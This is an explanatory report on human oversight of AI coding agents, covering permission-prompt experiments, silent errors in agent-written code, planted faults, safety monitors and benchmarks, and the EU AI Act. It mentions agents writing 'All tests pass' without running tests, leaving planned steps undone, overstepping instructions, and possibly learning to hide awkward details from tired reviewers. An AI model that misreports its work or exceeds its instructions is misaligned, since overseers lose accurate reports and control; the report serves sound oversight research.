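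Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) offers some evidence that good supervisors delegate more. In about 400,000 sessions, people made roughly 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. Each instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Experts' sessions were also about twice as likely to end in verified success.

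But "verified" meant that a model judged the session successful and found a sign such as a passing test, saved code or the user's confirmation. All of these signs could be present despite a silent error. The expertise rating also took into account what users had asked the agent to verify, so those who checked more were more likely to be rated as experts.

Whether it is reasonable to stop approving each step depends on what can go wrong before anyone reviews the result. A developer can usually undo a bad edit, but some commands are hard to reverse, such as deleting a whole folder. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that about one action in 310 matched a pattern for such commands. Interrupting the agent is a poor defence against them because the deletion may finish before the user reacts. A permission prompt appears before the command runs, so the user can still prevent the damage if they read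 it.

### One dangerous command among many prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of whether people check what AI agents report about their own work. The company hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the test measured, and approving the prompt did no harm.

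Of them, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Most of the failure was therefore present from the start. If everyone had done as well as the early group, about 179 testers would have caught the command, and 874 would still have missed it. In the JPL trial, by contrast, most people checked at first and then stopped.

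Habituation could explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when the command would appear. If the timing depended on elapsed time, testers who clicked through prompts quickly would have been more likely to have seen 50 by then, and they may have been less careful from the start.

Anthropic was also justifying a change to its product. In "auto mode", a classifier (software that judges each action) replaces most of the prompts. The classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026, and in October it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps.

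People probably did worse in this test than they would at work, because they had no code of their own to lose, much as the JPL participants had no real robots at risk. Anthropic acknowledges in an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. At that stage, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. But the test suggests that few people review prompts that carefully, at least when nothing of theirs is at risk.

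Records of ordinary use suggest the same, but they are not conclusive. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, which may be about right if nearly all the commands were harmless. About half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt.

Users rejected plans much more often than single actions (39% against 3%). They may read plans more closely, but a plan also contains more to object to. If a person had an independent 3% chance of objecting to each step, they would reject a 16-step plan 1 − 0.97<sup>16</sup> ≈ 39% of the time. A user may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, without having found a mistake.

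### Silent errors in finished code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice errors in an agent's finished work, rather than dangerous steps in permission prompts. Thirty-six people who knew Python each used a coding agent on six short tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct on one task, failed an automatic test on another, and passed the test despite containing an error on the third. The instructions included a warning that the test covered only basic functions. After the first round, participants saw how their solutions had done.

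In one task, the code had to total a customer's charges, and the silent error made it ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants fixed the silent error in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%). After each task they rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and they gave a 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks in which they left the error in place (79%). On average, they were almost as confident when they had failed as when they had succeeded.

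The researchers traced each attempt through the logs to see where the checking had broken down:

| How the attempt ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required automatic test | 6 |
| Did extra checks, but only general ones | 23 |
| Tested a relevant risk, but not the one that had gone wrong | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the error but did not recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the error but did not fix it | 4 |
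| Fixed the error after a targeted check | 26 |
| Fixed the error in another way | 2 |

People checked beyond the required test in 65 of the 71 tasks. Of the 43 failures, 34 happened because people's checks could not have exposed the error, including the six in which they made no extra check. One common general check was to ask the agent to look over its own code without saying what to look for.

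Many of the AutoCAMS students who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened all the evidence they needed. They had learned which readings belonged to each fault, whereas the programmers had to work out for themselves what might be wrong and invent a test for it. When programmers produced the right evidence, they understood it in 30 of 35 cases. The other five cases resemble those of the students, who opened the evidence but missed what it meant.

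Participants got better at checking with practice, but they didn't check more often. They made extra checks in about 92% of tasks with a silent error in the first round and 91% in the second. In the second round, though, they produced evidence of the error more often (57% of tasks, up from 42%) and recognized it in 19 of 20 cases, compared with 11 of 15 in the first. Just before the second round, they had learned which of their first three solutions were wrong, and one participant said this made them suspect a trap. Developers at work may never get this feedback, because nobody tells them when they have missed a silent error.

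Success also depended on programming skill and on the error. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Fix rates for individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This weakens the case that the habits of Claude Code's long-term users reflect good judgment, although 36 people are too few to rule out a moderate benefit from experience.

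People typed at about the same rate whether they fixed the error or missed it, so a count of keystrokes would have been a poor guide to who was checking. They spent 62% of the time not typing when they fixed the error, compared with 43% when they missed it, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. They also took longer when they fixed it, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8, though some of that time would have gone on the repair.

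### What a visible failure does to the next check

A failed automatic test may make people more careful with the next task. Participants fixed a silent error in 12 of 24 tasks (50%) when it came straight after a failed test, but in 1 of 11 (9%) when they had completed one correct task in between.

Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive because the second group had only six people. The 9% is also oddly low. If a visible failure made people careful and the effect then wore off, their success rate should have returned to its usual level, which was 39% across all 71 tasks and about the same for participants who had not yet seen a failure in the round. To explain the 9%, one correct task would have had to make people much worse than usual. Chance is a likelier explanation for much of the gap, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

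The AutoCAMS students, by contrast, kept checking long after an early failure, but they had been told to check and knew how. The programmers had to decide for themselves what to test, which may be harder to keep up.

### The shortcuts developers use

Developers who use agents every day don't try to check everything. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 of them in July and August 2025, 12 of them from Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers rarely watched an agent as it worked, but gave it small jobs and reviewed the results using four shortcuts.

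Some users put effort into agreeing a plan with the agent, then assumed that it had followed the plan. This saves a lot of reading and can prevent misunderstandings, but in the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, agents left about 28% of the planned steps undone on average. An agent can also make mistakes while carrying out a good plan, such as the discarded database instructions.

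Many relied on passing tests. One developer argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, nobody would need to read the code. That could work if the tests covered every requirement, but writing such tests can be as hard as reading the code. The silent errors in *Looks Fine to Me* all passed the supplied test. Developers who rely on tests also need to confirm that the tests ran, by checking the log or rerunning them, because an agent can write "All tests pass" without running any.

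As a third shortcut, developers skimmed the code, the agent's explanations and its summary of the changes. One developer described comparing what the agent had done with the reasons it gave, which can reveal an action that doesn't fit its stated purpose. But if the agent has misunderstood the job, its explanation and summary may repeat the misunderstanding, just as the paper chart on the *Royal Majesty* repeated the error in the GPS position.

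Developers tended to trust the agent on unfamiliar work because they had no way to judge the results. One read every line of a feature, thought it looked right, and released it, despite not having known the programming language a month earlier. Another gave the same job to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement is useful evidence if the agents tend to make different mistakes, but two models trained on similar code may misread an ambiguous request in the same way.

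Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since agents produce more code than anyone can review in full. Developers also checked more carefully when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code that had to work within a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes built only for a demonstration. This fits the rule that a check should be worth the effort, unless a team later builds a product on the prototype and so relies on code that nobody has read.

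## What keeps human oversight effective when people work from summaries?

A person in the loop can overrule an automated system, but they will stop an error only if four things happen. They have to open the details behind the summary, the details have to show the error, they have to notice it, and they have to act before it does harm. The chance of stopping an error is therefore

P(stop) = P(open) × P(shown) × P(noticed) × P(in time),

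where each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an operator opens the details behind 30% of wrong summaries. The details show the error in 80% of those cases, the operator notices it 60% of the time, and then acts in time 90% of the time. That gives

0.3 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 ≈ 13%.

About seven errors in eight get through, although only one of the four numbers is below one half. Perfecting one step at a time has very different effects:

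| Step that always succeeds | Chance of stopping an error |
|---|---|
| None | 13% |
| Opening the details | 43% |
| Details show the error | 16% |
| Noticing it | 22% |
| Acting in time | 14% |

The weakest step varies by setting. The AutoCAMS students opened nearly everything, so noticing errors mattered more for them. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* usually looked beyond the summary, but most of the checks that missed the error could not have exposed it.

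The table is also based on the assumption that improving one step doesn't affect the others. Suppose a rule makes the operator open the details every time, and the operator responds by just clicking through them, noticing only 20% of the errors on the screen. The chance becomes 1 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.9 ≈ 14%, so the rule makes almost no difference.

### Getting people to open the details

Trainees who have seen a system fail have a reason to check the details behind its summaries. An early failure made the AutoCAMS students more careful, but Reichenbach and colleagues found that they did not take significantly longer to decide.

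Staged failures can also make people less willing to use a good system. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people made diagrams with an AI tool that failed 10%, 30% or 50% of the time, and those who saw more errors used it less. That was a reasonable response to a worse tool, but a trainee who sees two staged failures in ten practice runs may expect a 20% error rate from a system that fails once in 100 uses. Trainers would have to explain how often the system really fails.

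They would also have to stage the kinds of failure that people need to catch. In an experiment by Bahner and colleagues, for example, experiencing missed alarms did not help students catch a wrong diagnosis.

Random spot checks give operators a different reason to look at the underlying data, because a supervisor may compare any of their decisions with it. Dodge's inspection plan offers one way to decide how many decisions to check, provided operators can't predict which ones. Suppose an operator approves 200 summaries a day, two of them wrong, and a supervisor thoroughly rechecks ten at random. The supervisor has about a 10% chance of finding a wrong one on any given day, and about an 87% chance of finding at least one over 20 working days.

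Spot checks can therefore reveal that errors are getting through, but they are unlikely to stop any particular one. The game-theory models of trust suggest that spot checks may also make operators more careful, but those models describe simulated players. If each recheck takes five minutes, the supervisor in the example spends 50 minutes a day rechecking.

An organization can instead make every check compulsory. *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) describes CoSLR, a tool that helps researchers review the literature on a topic. Its AI agents draft search terms, summaries and reports, and stop at certain points until the researcher makes a decision. After a short time with the tool, 22 of 63 people surveyed (35%) said they would trust its summaries and reports without further human checking.

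These findings are self-reported, and the survey had no comparison group that used the tool without checkpoints. But they point to a weakness in any compulsory step. Software that requires someone to press "accept" can't easily make them compare the summary with the evidence first.

### Warnings when someone seems to over-trust

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, found that displaying a system's confidence all the time may not be enough to prompt checks when they matter. In their experiment, 116 people guided a simulated drone along a road. At each checkpoint, they chose whether to let the drone look for potholes or to inspect a picture themselves. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather and 50% in bad weather. Okamura and Yamada designed the pictures so that people would be right more than 75% of the time on average.

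An on-screen indicator always showed the drone's current reliability, but people who had only the indicator did not change their behaviour when they were relying on the drone too much.

Other groups also received a warning. The software treated a person as over-trusting if they chose the drone when they would have done better by hand, and had already done so at at least one of the previous two checkpoints. Depending on the group, the warning was a red triangle, a falling tone, the message "This choice might not be a good idea", or a drone with cartoon eyes. The warnings significantly changed people's choices, and one of the warned groups had significantly higher sensitivity (d′) than the group without warnings.

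People may stop noticing a constant indicator, but a warning that appears after a questionable choice is hard to miss. However, the software could time its warnings well only because the researchers had set the drone's reliability. This method can't catch errors that a system doesn't detect, because the system will report high confidence and give no warning.

### Putting the error where people can see it

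Designers can make more errors visible by showing how old the data is and whether any inputs are missing. A display that reads "battery 60%, reported 12 minutes ago" gives the operator a reason to doubt the number, and "9 of 10 robots reporting" reveals a missing robot that an average would hide. On the *Royal Majesty*, the small letters in the chart room did not alert the officers to the loss of satellite position. A line on the main console such as "no satellite position since 12:52" would have made it clear.

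Every such label gives people more to read. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* notes that people who must continually monitor this kind of information may have a heavier workload. Designers can limit this extra work by showing the age of a reading only when the reading is too old for the task.

A summary can also link each claim to its evidence. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, with three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an AI agent that operates a web browser and produces a trace as it works. The trace lists the agent's plan and actions, summarizes them and includes screenshots.

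In their first study, people gave the agent three set tasks and could correct it while it worked. Of 31 completed attempts, 16 ended with a wrong result. Ten of the 12 people who asked how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes got the wrong answer. The most common fault was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. This happened to six people, and only three noticed. Another participant, who was ordering pizza, believed the trace when it showed three items in the basket, but the basket held two.

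Participants found the trace long and repetitive, so the second study tried three shorter displays. One was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and another was a short written account with clickable citations. The third was a specification that listed the task's requirements, with ticks beside those the agent had met, and the agent's assumptions.

| Display | Wrong answers caught | All answers judged correctly | Average time |
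|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 390 seconds |
| Citations | 52% | 63% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 77% | 525 seconds |

Each display had its own three tasks, so the specification may have looked better partly because its tasks were easier. The participants' explanations are more informative. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because an agent can follow sensible steps and still misread a page. One participant preferred the specification because it showed what the agent had failed to find, while the other displays suggested "confidence in the result when there really wasn't any".

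For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new interface around the specification. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the reader to the relevant passage of the trace and highlighted the evidence in a screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the new interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
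|---|---|---|
| All answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts in the second row are derived from the published averages. People caught the same number of wrong answers with either display. The small gain in accuracy came from people accepting two correct answers that they had rejected with the ordinary trace. When people missed an error, they were more confident with the new interface, which would make them less likely to look again.

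These results are uncertain because the study had only 12 participants. The 95% interval for the effect on the time taken to catch errors includes zero, and the interval for the effect on confidence barely excludes zero. The study also cannot rule out a moderate gain in accuracy. Participants could use a browser, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the two displays.

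The design of the ticks may explain the misplaced confidence. The researchers prepared the annotations by hand, and the annotations followed the agent's account even where it was wrong. The interface showed a green tick wherever the trace recorded that the agent had met a requirement. The links let users reach the agent's evidence faster, but they all led to the agent's own record. One participant said they could check particular facts but not whether the agent had searched thoroughly.

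Links are still useful when they lead to something the agent didn't write, such as test output or the current contents of a shopping basket. The participant with the pizza order could have checked it just by opening the basket and counting the items.

### Planting faults

People searching for something rare often miss it, and one remedy is to make it appear more often. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports experiments in which people searched for a letter T among Ls. In one part of the first experiment, participants saw 250 displays, 10% of which contained a target. In the other part, the researchers added 50 displays. For about half the participants, every added display contained a target, and the software pointed it out after each answer. People found more of the real targets when the researchers planted extra ones, with no significant increase in false alarms.

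A later experiment tracked the eyes of 32 people as they looked for a T or an O. They found 75.6% of the real targets when the researchers had also planted targets, and 68.0% when there were no planted targets. With planted targets, people looked earlier at letters that resembled the target planted most often, but they did not look at more of the letters before giving up.

When the researchers planted only one of two targets, people got better at finding that one and no better at finding the other. Planting false "All tests pass" claims in agents' reports may therefore teach people to check whether the tests ran, but it probably won't help them find code that ignores refunds.

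The experiments also needed many planted targets. In the first experiment, they outnumbered the real targets by two to one. Airports' threat image projection systems use far fewer, adding a pre-recorded X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to between 1% and 4% of passengers' bags. If the screener presses the button for a suspected threat, the system immediately shows whether the image was planted.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport had seen over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners who spotted more planted images also did better in the covert tests. A planted-image score one standard deviation higher was associated with almost 50% higher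 odds of passing.

This is good evidence that planted faults can show who is still noticing things, which a click log can't. The study had no group without planted images, so it doesn't show whether planting them made the screeners better. Screeners also found planted images more easily than real items, and Buser and colleagues cite an earlier study in which screeners thought about a third of such images looked unrealistic.

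A fair assessment of one person takes many planted faults. Psychologists measure the reliability of a test on a scale from 0, where scores are pure chance, to 1, where they contain no random error. If a test has reliability r, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts that a test k times as long will have reliability

kr / [1 + (k − 1)r].

At the airport, roughly 100 images gave screeners' scores a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups. A reliability of 0.9, which is preferable when someone's job depends on the result, would take about 390 images. Over the four years, screeners became harder to tell apart as their scores rose towards the maximum. By the last six months, reaching 0.9 would have required 728 images, more than any screener saw.

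If 3% of agent reports contained a planted fault, a developer who reads 20 reports a day would take about 167 working days to receive 100 faulty ones. A team could pool its results and learn sooner whether the group as a whole was missing errors.

Planting also carries a risk that covert tests don't. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who learns a suspicious image was not planted may wrongly assume the bag is safe. Whoever plants a fault also has to make sure it can't do harm. In Anthropic's permission-prompt test, approving the planted command had no effect, but a false reading planted in a real control room would need someone ready to remove it.

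### Judging before seeing the aid's answer

If people reach their own view before they see the aid's answer, they can compare the two and are less likely to interpret the evidence to fit the aid's answer. Designers call a requirement to decide first a cognitive forcing function, because it makes a person think at the moment of decision. The major drawback is that the person has to do the work that the aid was supposed to save.

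The evidence from AI-assisted writing is mixed. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compares several prompts that make people think about an AI's plan before they accept it. The rate at which people accepted faulty work varied by prompt, but most of the differences were not statistically significant. People tended to judge projects less accurately when the researchers had planted errors in them.

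Judging first doesn't fully protect people from bad advice either. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) asked members of the public to answer science questions and doctors to diagnose patients. For each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw a simulated AI assistant's answer and confidence, and could then change their own answer. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10.

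All the doctors had already committed to a diagnosis. Yet when they trusted the assistant highly, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

Srinivasan and Thomason then tested an assistant that adjusted its explanations to how much the user trusted it. When trust was high, the assistant added reasons its answer might be wrong, and people accepted its wrong answers 10–23% less often. When trust was low, it added reasons in favour of its answer, and people rejected correct answers 13–31% less often. Showing the same explanations every time generally helped less and sometimes made matters worse, perhaps because people stopped reading them closely.

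The simpler step of making highly trusting people wait ten seconds before they could accept the assistant's answer also reduced over-reliance in the science task. But showing people with low trust a false "AI is thinking..." message for ten seconds did not make them more willing to accept good advice.

These methods require a measure of how much the user trusts the system. People in the experiment reported their trust after every problem, which would soon annoy someone at work. The researchers could not accurately infer trust from how people used the assistant. For now, a short pause before the most consequential decisions is easier to implement, as long as those decisions are rare enough that people don't learn to wait it out.

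### Acting in time

Noticing an error doesn't help if the agent has already permanently deleted a folder. Designers can make the system wait for approval before irreversible actions and leave the rest for later review. A prompt only for hard-to-reverse actions would appear about once in five typical sessions, at the rate Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found, which is rare enough that people might still read it.

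Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, list this kind of gate among many possible remedies, which they do not test. They also suggest that an agent finish a logical unit of work and then present all the changes together. A reviewer can judge related changes better side by side, but this helps only if the agent can still reverse them. The reviewer also needs the authority to say no. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers not benefit from approving the work, and that employers drop targets that reward people for approving more of it.

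### Leaving routine checks to software

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource. It compares a guard program that sends a person five agent actions a day with one that sends 500. The person can read each of the five carefully, but by the three-hundredth harmless request they are likely to approve whatever comes next. On this view, a guard that sends a human every action it flags as risky can make the system less safe.

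Suppose a monitoring program flags 80% of harmful actions, and a person who has only a few flags to read blocks 70% of the harmful actions it flags. Together they stop 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of harmful actions, compared with 13% for the operator at the start. The program may also be faster than a person, and it doesn't tire.

However, the monitor's list of flags is another summary for people to trust. In the example, nobody looks at the 20% of harmful actions that the monitor misses. Someone who sees only the flagged actions may come to take the lack of a flag as proof that an action is safe, like the participants in the robot experiment who stopped watching the map and waited for alerts.

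How good such monitors are depends on what they have to find. A blatantly dangerous command is fairly easy. A choice that looks reasonable but isn't what the user wanted is much harder, and Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a benchmark called AgentMonBench to test it. It contains 300 software cases of three kinds:

- In 100 cases, the researchers deleted some requirements from the instructions. The monitor has to find the places where the code depends on a decision that the instructions no longer settle.
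- In another 100, they made five changes to working code that altered what it did but still passed the existing tests. For example, a program that should count only exact matches might also accept answers with a similar meaning.
- The last 100 come from real sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had decided. The monitor sees only what happened before the objection and has to identify the decision and the evidence for it.

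Sun and colleagues tested eight language models as monitors. In the real sessions, the best model found at least one correct piece of evidence 61% of the time. This measure is generous because it does not count false alarms, and one relevant passage may not be enough to understand the problem.

The 61% score was also achieved with help, from software Sun and colleagues wrote to sort the record into a graph linking each request to the agent's actions and response. The software follows fixed rules and uses no language model. Without it, the best score was 55%. The graph improved most of the scores, but finding the evidence and understanding it remained separate problems. On the altered code, one of the strongest models, GPT-5.6 Sol, got much better at locating the changes (from 0.46 to 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1) but no better at explaining what they did.

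Monitors also did worse on long records, where people most need help. Without the graph, three of the models averaged 67% on the shortest third of the real sessions and 42% on the longest third.

The researchers then connected their software to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for five research tasks. Codex mentioned none of the key problems by itself and all of them with the software. The five cases were chosen to illustrate the tool, so they can't show how often it would work. In one of them, a check of an online service had passed only because the program reused a saved response and never contacted the service. The flag for this problem is useful because it includes what happened and where to find the evidence, so users can verify the problem instead of trusting the monitor.

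In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, reviewers labelled 125 agent actions by risk, and their agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.52). If people disagree about what is risky, even a monitor built on a better model can't match everyone's judgment, so users need some control over what it flags.

The objection about trusting another summary is therefore right about monitors that people never check. A team can address it by applying the earlier measures to the monitor too, planting harmful actions to see which it flags and reviewing a random sample of what it let through. These checks take much less time than reading every action, and they test whether the monitor is reliable, which it can't establish itself. The monitor should also work from the action log and the state of the files rather than from the agent's self-report, or it may repeat the agent's mistakes.

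### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them for effective human oversight during use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias, the possible tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much. Suppliers must enable overseers to remain aware of this tendency, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions.

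Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use. Software that ranks job applicants generally counts as high-risk. A coding agent doesn't qualify just because it acts on its own. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the duty was to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Suppliers need the amended timetable to know whether the duty already applies to them.

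Requiring overseers to be aware of automation bias is a modest requirement. The AutoCAMS students all knew that the aid could be wrong, and many still followed it. Article 14 does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A supplier could include a warning about automation bias, a details page and a stop button, and the person using them might still stop only 13% of errors. Testing overseers with planted faults would give a supplier or regulator much better evidence of whether oversight was effective.

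### Whether agents push people out of the loop

Mitchell and colleagues argue that present designs make good oversight harder the longer people do it. They start from an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice people get at the job they must take over when it fails. Someone who supervises an agent has to follow a long, fast stream of actions, judge them as an expert would, and stay alert through many harmless requests. Meanwhile, they do less of the underlying work, so their skill and their grasp of the situation decline.

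They add that the decline could reinforce itself. Developers train many AI systems on people's approval. If tired reviewers approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training may favour agents that write confident summaries and hide awkward details. Those summaries would then make the next reviewer less careful.

Mitchell and colleagues question whether people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions and asks for permission. They also argue that better tools won't be enough, since an interface can't give a tired reviewer a break or restore a skill the reviewer no longer practises. They say oversight is still needed because laws require it now, and because the well-aligned AI that some expect to make it unnecessary depends on future advances.

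The argument is plausible, but the evidence for a lasting decline among people who oversee agents is limited. Much of it comes from developers' own accounts and studies of other activities, such as a brain-recording study of people who wrote essays with an AI. Some experiments suggest otherwise. The AutoCAMS students could still diagnose faults well without the aid, and the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* got better at fixing silent errors after feedback.

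Those experiments lasted hours, and skills may take months or years to fade. But the results suggest that the outcome depends on whether people keep practising and find out what they missed. Mitchell and colleagues seem to agree, since they recommend regular work without AI, planted errors and rotation between tasks. They also recognize that measuring how well people oversee a system is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results to judge staff instead of to fix the display.
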